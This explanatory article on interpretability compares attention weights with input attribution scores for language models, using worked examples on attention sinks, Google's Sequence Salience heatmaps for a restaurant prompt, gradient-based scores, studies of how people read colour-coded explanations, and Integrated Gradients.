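# Input attribution scores and attention weights for explaining single predictions of a language model

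## One predicted token: attention weights and attribution scores over its input

Input attribution methods score the parts of a machine-learning model's input to explain a single output. For a language model, the output is usually one predicted word and the parts are the words before it. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are", where correct English has "is". To investigate which earlier words "are" depended on, a user can apply an attribution method, which gives each of those words a score. The scores are usually drawn as a heatmap over the text. A high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the model matched the verb to the nearest noun instead of to "key". This example comes from *Week 7*, course notes on attribution from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group.

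The model also computes attention weights over the same words, which measure how much each attention head draws on each earlier word. The model computes these weights as part of every prediction, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. They are never negative, and in most models the weights of one head add up to 1, so a heatmap of them looks like a heatmap of attribution scores. But the two can differ on which word mattered most, and even on whether a word helped or hurt the prediction. These differences can occur in a single head with only three input words.

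### How a model predicts one token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Most current models do this with a transformer, the neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of this computation for the variant that generates text from left to right.

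The model starts by looking up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector's length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

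After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the top logit by 0.57 raises its token's probability from 67% to 78%. Raising all three logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

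To generate text, the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. When the model predicts the tenth token of an answer, its input is the prompt plus the nine tokens already generated. Each generated token is therefore an output at one step and part of the input at every later step.

Because the blocks only ever add to the residual stream, and because the unembedding is a plain multiplication, the logit of any candidate token splits into a sum:

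logit = (what each attention head added) + (what each feedforward block added) + (what the last token's embedding added)

Models rescale the residual stream before the unembedding by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The terms of the split therefore add up exactly only if one treats that scale as a constant, which is the usual practice.

### What one head adds

Attention blocks contain many heads working in parallel. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all, and the largest has 126 layers and 16,128 heads. All of them follow the same recipe. A head computes a query vector *q* at the current position, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* at every position it has access to, which in a left-to-right model means the current position and those before it. It then computes

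sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

head output = (Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ) W

Here sⱼ is this head's attention logit for token j, which is separate from the logit of a candidate next token. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, keeps the attention logits in a workable range. The softmax in the middle line turns them into attention weights aⱼ. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a matrix W, and adds the result to the residual stream.

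The query and keys alone determine the attention weights. A token's contribution at a given weight depends on its value vector, which is computed with different learned parameters. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. This separation is the main problem with treating attention weights as a measure of importance. A head can place nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, in which case the token adds almost nothing to the head's output.

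Measuring a token's effect on a prediction requires following its value vector through to the logit. Multiplying vⱼ by W and taking the dot product with the candidate token's unembedding vector gives rⱼ, the amount token j would add to that candidate's logit if it had all of the head's attention. Its actual contribution is aⱼ × rⱼ, and the head's total contribution is the sum of these products. Ferrando and colleagues give the formula, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same quantity to split a logit by layer, head and source position.

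### Three tokens through one head

In a simple example, an attention head at the last position of a text divides its attention among three earlier tokens, A, B and C, with a negligible weight on its own position. The attention logits are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by the total of 10 gives attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Before weighting, the value vectors' contributions to a candidate token's logit are 0.1, 3 and −1. The head therefore adds 0.07 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.57 to that logit.

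| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Push of the value vector | 0.1 | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution (weight × push) | 0.07 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention logit | −0.33 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Drop in the output on removal | −1.10 | 0.61 | −0.17 |

A receives most of the attention and contributes about an eighth of the output. B has less than a third of A's attention weight but contributes slightly more than 100% of the output, and C makes a small negative contribution.

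The gradient row measures how fast the output changes when one attention logit changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a softmax head, the gradient is aⱼ × (rⱼ − 0.57), the token's weight times the difference between its push and the head's output. Raising A's attention logit by 0.1 shifts the weights to about 0.721, 0.186 and 0.093, and lowers the output from 0.57 to 0.538. A's own push is positive, but more attention to A lowers the output because the added weight comes mainly from B. The three gradients add up to zero because raising all three attention logits by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

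Removing a token is a larger intervention of the same kind. Without A, B and C share the weight of 1 in their old proportion of two to one, and the output becomes ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 1, or 1.67. This is an increase of 1.10, shown in the table as a drop of −1.10. The output falls to −0.04 without B and rises to 0.74 without C. In a single head, the drop always equals the gradient divided by (1 − aⱼ). The two measures therefore agree in sign but differ by the largest factor for the token with the most attention, so A's gradient of −0.33 is a poor guide to the effect of removing A.

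Attention weight, contribution, sensitivity and effect of removal are four different quantities, and only the contributions add up to the head's output. A has the largest attention weight, but B has the largest contribution. Removing A has the largest effect, but it strengthens the prediction even though A's contribution is positive. A token's attention weight is exactly the amount the logit would gain for each extra unit of push from that token. It doesn't include the size or direction of the push.

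"Removal" is ambiguous. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate tests in which the model recomputes its attention after the change from tests that hold the attention weights at their original values. If the weights stay fixed, zeroing A's value vector lowers the output by exactly A's contribution, 0.07. Their perturbation also keeps the token's position in the text and sets its embedding to zero. If the three-token head reads the embeddings directly and has no constant terms, a zero embedding gives A an attention logit of 0. The weights become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and the output becomes 1.25, a drop of −0.68. The drop from removing A is thus −1.10, −0.68 or 0.07, each correct for a different procedure.

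In a full model, a head's contribution counts only what the head writes directly toward the logit, and other components may cancel that output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows this in a four-layer model, where later layers erase the output of an early head, making its direct contribution a misleading measure of its role. Removing a component can instead understate its role, because other components sometimes compensate. After the first layer, a position also no longer represents a single token. By the middle of the network, the vector at A's position also holds information from the tokens before A, and a head that attends to it draws on all of them. Bau Lab therefore recommends in its notes using raw attention for narrow questions, such as whether a given head attends to the previous token, and advises against using it to rank the inputs behind an output.

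### Attention sinks

Tokens like A, called attention sinks, are common in large language models. They receive a great deal of attention but carry little content. The sink is most often the first token of the text, which in many models is a special start-of-text marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B places almost 80% of its attention on this marker in a typical prompt. The share of heads that give the marker more than 0.8 of their attention on average rises with model size in the Llama 3.1 family, from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

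One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Barbero and colleagues measured the value vectors and found that the marker's was the smallest and the apostrophe's the largest. High attention to the marker therefore means the head is effectively off. The softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so the head cannot give every token a low weight, but weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output.

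Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested that explanation by training models with an attention function that scores each token separately, without forcing the scores to add up to a fixed total. These models, which had up to a billion parameters, developed no sinks. The meaning of the first word is very unlikely to be the reason for sinks, because they also appeared when existing models were given random tokens. Counting a head as having a sink when its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3, the researchers found sinks in 99% of the heads of Llama 3 8B on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

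In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) attribute sinks at the first position to the way left-to-right models process the first token. It has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself and its value vector passes through unmixed. When they forced the sixteenth token into the same situation, the share of heads with a sink at that position, on the same 0.3 threshold, rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the first token's position code made little difference. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how early feedforward blocks then give a few tokens extremely large internal values. Normalisation squeezes these tokens into nearly the same vector whatever the prompt, so their keys stay nearly the same and many heads' queries can align with them.

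Sinks are useful to a model, and removing one can badly damage its predictions. Barbero and colleagues trained small models, of about 120 million parameters, with the start marker always in first place. With the marker present, the models had a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.69. Without it, the sinks vanished and the loss rose to 7.56. The researchers argue that attention to the sink keeps the heads from mixing the tokens' information too much. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" disturbed the vectors at other positions far more when the marker was missing. This complicates attribution, because removing a token with almost no content of its own can have a very large effect. Its absence sends attention elsewhere, as the absence of A does in the small example.

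Dropping the sink from an attention heatmap and rescaling the remaining weights does not help much. In the three-token head, this would leave B with 0.67 and C with 0.33, so C would appear to support the prediction half as much as B, although C actually works against it.

Some newer designs reduce or remove sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a learned gate that can shrink a head's output, which gives the head another way to contribute little. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Prediction did not get worse, and in their 15-billion-parameter models it improved slightly. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a different remedy in OpenAI's GPT-OSS and in MiMo-V2-Flash, where each head has an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax.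 The weights on real tokens can then add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to nearly nothing. Even so, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports sinks in GPT-OSS 20B, stronger in some layers than in others. An attention heatmap thus depends heavily on how the architecture lets a head contribute little, and two models that predict about equally well can produce very different heatmaps.

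### Weighting attention by the value vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed restoring the missing factor by multiplying each token's attention weight by the length of its value vector after the matrix W. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages using BERT, an older model that reads in both directions and fills in blanked-out words. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to punctuation and to a separator token, [SEP]. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights but small contributions, because the vectors were short where the weights were high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.06, practically no relation, for ordinary words.

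Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of words like "the" through the value vectors, which an attention heatmap does not show. In a German-to-English translation model, the same measure matched source words to their translations more accurately than the raw weights did.

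Value-weighted attention corrects for sinks. In the three-token head, it gives A 0.07, B 0.60 and C 0.10, so A drops from first place to last. But a length has no sign, so C now ranks above A even though it pushes in the opposite direction. In a real head, a long vector may also point in a direction that doesn't affect the predicted token. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) adds that the measure ignores everything outside attention, including every feedforward block. Value-weighted attention therefore describes what a head gathers better than attention weights do, but it doesn't fully explain why the model predicted "are".

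### Scores, targets and faithfulness

An attribution score measures how much one part of the input mattered to a chosen output, called the target. The target must be a definite quantity, such as the logit of "are", the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", or the log-probability of a whole sentence. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a score has no fixed meaning until one specifies the target, what the calculation holds constant, and which parts of the input can receive a score.

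A head's attention weights are the same for every candidate token, but the pushes differ. In the example, the weights stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the pushes for a rival token are 0.1, −2 and 4. The contributions to the rival's logit are then 0.07, −0.40 and 0.40, so C lowers the original candidate's logit but raises the rival's the most. If the target is the original candidate's logit minus the rival's, the contributions become 0, 1.00 and −0.50. A receives 0.7 of the head's attention but has no direct effect on the choice between the two candidates, because it raises both logits equally.

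Researchers judge explanation scores by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it reflects what the model did. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to highlight the words that justify an answer and comparing the highlights with the scores. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the output actually depended on. A heatmap with a high score on "cabinets" is plausible to anyone who has made that mistake in writing, and it would be just as plausible if the score were high by chance.

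Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers instead use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. The 2019 dispute over whether attention weights count as explanations was partly about which proxy to accept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a testable definition, under which scores are faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, the observed effects of a stated set of changes to the input or to the model's internal variables. By that standard, 0.07 is a faithful score for A if the test holds attention fixed, and −1.10 is faithful if the test deletes A and lets the other weights rescale, but the attention weight of 0.7 predicts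 neither effect.

The same definition also requires that the model has seen such changes in training. The small models with the missing start marker don't meet this condition, because they had never seen a text without the marker. Their loss therefore jumped at least partly because the input was unfamiliar. Removing the marker did cause the jump, but the jump is a doubtful measure of how much any ordinary prediction depended on the marker.

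Attribution methods fall into three broad families. Removal methods delete or mask part of the input, run the model again and use the change in the target as the score. Propagation methods distribute the target's value backward layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it, until the shares reach the input tokens. Methods that combine attention weights across layers are similar. Gradient methods compute how steeply the target changes with each token's embedding. They are fast enough to run while a user waits because one backward pass gives the slopes for every token.

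## Sequence Salience: gradient scores displayed over a restaurant prompt

Sequence Salience, a tool that Google researchers released in 2024, makes use of that speed. A developer clicks on part of a model's answer, sees a heatmap of gradient scores over the text before it, edits the prompt and runs it again. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a way to find faults in long prompts. The tool is a module of the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), an open-source program for inspecting machine-learning models in a web browser.

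### A recommendation to eat quiche

In the main example, a developer wants a model to recommend dishes from a restaurant menu. The prompt starts with the instruction "Analyze a menu item in a restaurant" and continues with three worked examples. Each example gives a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, a one-line analysis and a recommendation. The prompt then gives a new diner, who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, and a new dish, Quiche Lorraine. Google's small Gemma Instruct 2B model correctly describes the quiche as a tart with cheese and eggs. It then gives the recommendation "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

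The developer selects the recommendation and asks for one score per sentence. In *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a walkthrough by Google's People + AI Research team, the darkest segment is the instruction at the top. The analysis lines of the three examples come next, and the darkest of those is in an example about onion soup. The diner dislikes onions and, according to the analysis, the soup contains them, but the example's recommendation is "You have to try it." Apparently someone copied that line from another example and forgot to change it.

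The darkest line in the onion soup example was the correct analysis, and the faulty recommendation was just below it. The heatmap led the developer to the right part of the prompt, but the developer still had to read the example to find the contradiction.

In a guided exercise on the same prompt, Google changed the faulty line to "Avoid" and reran the model. Gemma then wrote that the dish contains eggs and cheese, "which you don't like", and recommended "Avoid." The recommendation was now right, but the analysis was wrong because the diner likes cheese and had said they couldn't eat eggs, not that they disliked them.

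Only the rerun showed that the faulty line affected the recommendation. The recommendation went from wrong to right after the correction, but Google PAIR reports that the heatmap looked largely the same, so the heatmap could not have confirmed that the correction worked.

In the rerun, Gemma's new recommendation repeats the word that the correction introduced, so Gemma may be comparing the dish with the diner's needs or may simply be copying the only negative recommendation in the prompt. Running the prompt with a dish that suits the diner would help distinguish these explanations. The rerun also doesn't show that dark lines matter more than pale ones, because the developer changed only one line. Testing that would require changing some pale lines for comparison.

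Two further experiments in the walkthrough show other ways the heatmap and the output can fail to match. The developer added two principles to the prompt, one asking for a brief analysis and the other for clarity about dietary restrictions. With these just below the instruction, Gemma wrote that the dish contains eggs, "which you can't eat", and judged it "Not suitable for you." Moving the principles below the worked examples changed the heatmap greatly, spreading the colour over all the analysis lines, but the recommendation meant about the same.

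The other experiment uses an arithmetic problem about a snack booth's earnings, which Gemma answered with $995 instead of $895. The original heatmap was diffuse. After the developer removed some calculator annotations from the prompt, the colour concentrated on the numbers the calculation needed. Gemma still got the answer wrong, so high scores on the right inputs don't show that a model used them correctly.

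### From a selected sentence to one gradient per token

Sequence Salience feeds the existing prompt and answer back into the model together, so the model does not need to write the recommendation again. At each position a left-to-right model predicts the next token, so one pass gives the log-probability of every answer token given the tokens before it. A mask then keeps only the tokens that the user selected. The target is the sum of their log-probabilities, which is the log-probability of the selected sentence given everything before it.

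One backward pass then gives a gradient gᵢ for each input token, a vector with as many numbers as the token's embedding xᵢ. Google PAIR's *Components and Features* defines two ways of turning it into a score:

gradient norm = the length of gᵢ, or √(gᵢ · gᵢ)

gradient times input = gᵢ · xᵢ

Summing log-probabilities gives the uncertain tokens of a sentence most of the influence on its heatmap. If the model already gives a token a probability of 99.9%, a small increase in that token's logit raises its log-probability by only a thousandth as much. After three examples with the same layout, the model probably predicts the label "Recommendation:" with near certainty. The label's gradient is then close to zero, so the scores for the line mainly reflect the less predictable words after it.

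The backward pass also adds up the gradients from all selected output tokens before the module measures the length of the result. Suppose one output token gives the input "eggs" a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) and another gives it (−0.3, −0.4). Each gradient has a length of 0.5, but their sum is zero. "Eggs" would then be clearly coloured when the user selects either output token alone, but have no colour when the user selects both.

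### What the sign means

This invented example uses two-dimensional embeddings, which are enough to show how the methods differ, although real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The target is the log-probability of the recommendation to try the quiche.

| | cheese | eggs | tart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (4, −3) |
| Gradient | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.2) |
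| Gradient norm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Gradient norm ranks "tart" first and "cheese" last. It measures the fastest rate at which the target can change as a word's embedding moves. Moving the embedding of "eggs" by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient raises the target by about 0.1, and moving it the same distance the opposite way lowers the target by about as much. A gradient norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the recommendation from one that counts against it. Google used gradient norm for the quiche heatmap in its exercise, so the dark analysis line about onions could have made "worth trying" more or less likely.

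Gradient times input is a signed score that estimates how much the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant. For "cheese", the log-probability would fall by 1.0, which divides the probability of the recommendation by about 2.7, and for "eggs" it would rise by 1.0. "Tart" has the steepest gradient of the three, but the gradient is at right angles to the embedding, so shrinking the embedding slightly has almost no effect.

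According to Google PAIR, a negative score suggests that the prediction would be stronger without the token. This interpretation assumes that the slope stays roughly constant as the embedding shrinks to zero, and that a zero embedding has about the same effect as a missing token. In the three-token attention head from the previous section, zeroing a token's embedding changed the output by 0.68, while deleting the token changed it by 1.10.

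The sign also depends on whether the code differentiates the log-probability or the loss, which is minus the log-probability. Tenney and colleagues' sample code for gradient norm differentiates the loss. The norm is the same either way, but anyone who reuses the code for gradient times input will get −1.0 for "cheese" and 1.0 for "eggs", and must reverse the signs to get scores for the probability.

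With either method, a token that matters a great deal can score near zero because the slope is flat at that point. Google PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial on classifiers, warns that there is no simple way to distinguish such a token from an irrelevant one. Integrated Gradients, a slower method, reduces the problem by averaging slopes along a path.

The tutorial also includes a film review for which gradient times input gave scores with the opposite sign to the other methods' scores. In another, negative review, the words "actress" and "her" got positive scores from Integrated Gradients and slightly negative ones from LIME, a removal method that masks words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. When the team replaced the words with "actor" and "his", the classifier still judged the review negative, with about the same confidence. The scores disagreed about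 the effect of these words, but this simple edit showed that their gender had little effect on the prediction for that one sentence.

### Grouping, colour and layout

A long prompt has hundreds or thousands of tokens, many of them only pieces of words. So Sequence Salience can group tokens into words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or user-defined units. Each group's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

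Summing token scores favours long segments. With gradient norm, a line of 30 tokens that score 0.05 each gets 1.5, and a line of five tokens that score 0.2 each gets 1.0. The longer line looks more important even though each of its tokens has a quarter of the score. Averaging the scores per token reverses the order. So does joining all of a line's gradients into one vector and taking its norm, which gives 0.27 for the longer line and 0.45 for the shorter.

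This may have affected the quiche heatmap. Excluding labels, the analysis line for onion soup has ten words, the other two analysis lines have eight and six, and no other line in the examples has more than five. If every word had the same score, the analysis lines would still be the darkest in the examples, and the onion soup line would still be the darkest of the three. Length cannot explain why the seven-word instruction scored higher than all of them. But the instruction contains the first words of the prompt, near where attention sinks usually form, so some of its score may have little to do with its meaning.

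Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look more important than their scores imply. In their informal trials this was not a major problem, since short segments such as punctuation did not get high scores. But short segments would also score low if length determined the scores.

Summing signed scores creates a different problem, because they can cancel. In the invented example, "cheese" and "eggs" have gradient-times-input scores of 1.0 and −1.0, so a phrase made of both would score zero and have no colour. With gradient norm, the same phrase would score 1.5. The zero is a meaningful estimate that removing both words would leave the target about the same, but it hides one strong reason for the recommendation and one against it.

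The best way to group tokens depends on the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, lists the choice of unit, which can range from a piece of a word to a whole document, among the main difficulties in explaining large language models. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people group words themselves. In its user study, participants preferred explanations made by people to those from two automatic methods 64% of the time. The preference was especially clear on questions whose source text combined several facts. The study measured plausibility, not faithfulness.

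LIT draws unsigned scores in purple and signed scores on a scale from red (negative) to green (positive). Sequence Salience adapts the colour scale to the summed scores, and a slider lets the user make the colours stronger or weaker. The same shade can therefore represent different scores in two heatmaps. Heatmaps that look alike, such as those before and after the onion soup correction, share a relative pattern, but their scores may differ.

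By default, the module colours the background of running text, which preserves the prompt's layout and makes it easy to read. The user can switch to a separate box for each token. This shows exactly what the model received, but it breaks up words and lines, making a long prompt hard to scan.

The user can also replace the model's recommendation to try the quiche with an alternative target, such as "Avoid". The computation is the same, but the heatmap now shows which parts of the prompt would make "Avoid" more or less likely. With gradient times input, the user can subtract one target's scores from the other's to see which parts of the prompt favour one answer over the other. Subtracting gradient norms would not work, because a word's gradients for the two answers can have the same length but point in opposite directions.

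### Attention maps and token grids

LIT can also display attention weights. According to Google PAIR, the model supplies one set of weights per layer, with a grid for each head and a row and a column for each token. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore has 1,024 grids. For a 300-token prompt, a single prediction has one row of 300 weights in each grid, or 307,200 weights in all. A gradient method produces 300 scores for the same prediction.

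Averaging the grids makes the display smaller but mixes heads that have different functions. Unlike gradient scores, the averaged attention map also doesn't depend on the target, so "You" and "Avoid" would get the same map.

Gradient heatmaps and displays of attention weights are easy to confuse, partly because of how people describe them. Tenney and colleagues write that Gemma "attends" more strongly to the numbers in the revised arithmetic prompt, but their evidence is a heatmap of gradients. They did not measure attention weights in that comparison, and the weights could have followed a different pattern.

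Grids are also common for attribution scores. Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate text, and Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch, can draw a grid with input tokens along one side and output tokens along the other. Each cell shows how much one input token mattered to one output token. For the quiche answer, a grid could show that "eggs" had a large score for "might" and a small one for "trying". Sequence Salience would combine the two scores if the user selected the whole sentence. But a grid for 300 input tokens and 20 output tokens has 6,000 cells, and it turns the prompt into a list of labels that is hard to read as text.

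The latest version of LIT listed in Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) dates from 20 December 2024. Google PAIR's download page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes the program as a research project under active development by a small team. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends it to developers for debugging prompts. Sequence Salience works without extra programming for Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. Other models need an adapter that gives access to their gradients, which rules out models that companies offer only through a text interface.

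### How people read the colours

A heatmap is useful only if readers can infer roughly the right score from each colour. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 50 crowdworkers in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Each participant saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to a model that judges sentiment. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings was a distortion.

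The shade had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were lower in longer sentences and drifted upward during the experiment. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings too, which suggests that people partly rated how important they themselves thought the words were. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, commenting that it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

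Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and presentation order again affected the ratings. In another study with 60 people, they used real Integrated Gradients scores from a sentiment model. The effect of word length remained, so it does not depend on the colours being random.

That study also compared two remedies. Bar charts, which give a short word as much space as a long one, removed the effect of word length. An algorithm that adjusted the colours to cancel the expected errors removed the drift over time but introduced a different distortion for word length. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects. For example, readers still judged a word by its rank within the sentence as well as by its own score.

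Bars may be more accurate, but people don't necessarily like them. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study, with help from XLNet, a transformer classifier. The interface showed each word's attention weight, averaged over the heads of the last layer, as background colour, text brightness or a bar under the word.

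On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the highlighted words in systematic reviews 2.58 on average with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Bars also got the lowest ratings for the other types of article that the researchers compared. The experts found the model's predicted probability much more useful, with average ratings above 4. On a separate questionnaire, they reported the least frustration when the interface highlighted nothing. The study had no condition with attribution scores, so the low ratings could be due to the attention weights or to highlighting in general. The ratings measure how helpful the experts found the display, not whether it improved their decisions.

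The colour of one word can also affect how people read the next. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), 64 people rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences with random colours. Another 36 did the same with colours based on scores from SHAP, a method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of present and missing words. With random colours, a word's rating moved toward the colour of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York", and away from that colour if they did not.

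With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead, and they went in both directions. The evidence for neighbour effects is also much weaker than the evidence for the effect of a word's own colour. In the random-colour experiment, two of the three significant neighbour effects had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Neighbouring colours probably influence readers, but the experiments don't support a simple rule for correcting for it. Grouping "New" and "York" into one segment would at least avoid the problem within that phrase.

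In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application that shows Inseq scores as a grid of input and output tokens. The 18 participants, all computer science students, gave the grid a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. They still averaged at least 95% on the comprehension questions, whatever their experience with language models. But these questions covered all three parts of the application, and an explanation by another AI model appeared next to each display, so the result does not show that students could read the grid unaided.

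The application also checks the written explanations against the data. On the attribution scores page, between 87% and 92% of the statements passed, depending on the method. But a score alone could be enough for a statement to pass. In an explanation of the prompt "The capital of France is", the AI model wrote that the token "The" was significant because it "set the formal tone". The application marked this as verified because the token's average score, 0.16, was above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "The" mattered according to the method, but it contains no information about tone.

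## Integrated Gradients on 120 questions: how the choice of target changes the scores

Gradient scores such as those in Sequence Salience can miss an important input whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a small network that computes f(x) = min(x, 1). The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient norm and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

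Language models can behave the same way. When a prompt contains three separate clues to the next word and the model already gives that word a probability near 1, slightly strengthening or weakening one clue barely changes the log-probability. All three clues can then have gradients near zero, even though the model would no longer predict the word without them.

### Averaging the slope along a path

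Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢF(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

F is the target, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The slope of f is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1.

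In a language model, xᵢ is the embedding of token i and the dot is a dot product, so each token gets one signed number. With a baseline of zero, the method is gradient times input, except that it uses the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input instead of the gradient at the input.

In practice, a program adds up gradients at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced steps give 0.8 for the example, and 25 steps give 0.96. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so Integrated Gradients takes far more compute than a plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

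They could measure that error because the exact scores always add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. In the example, the only score is 1, which equals the output's rise from 0 to 1. Users can check completeness on any prediction without knowing which tokens mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps if the scores don't sum to the change in output.

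Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. A method that assigned the whole change in output to the first token would also satisfy it. Even sensible methods can divide the total differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages their effects over every order, gives each a score of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

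They nevertheless argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets a short list of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives new proofs from different sets of requirements. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the proofs give no reason to choose a straight line over another path.

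### Baselines and embeddings that match no token

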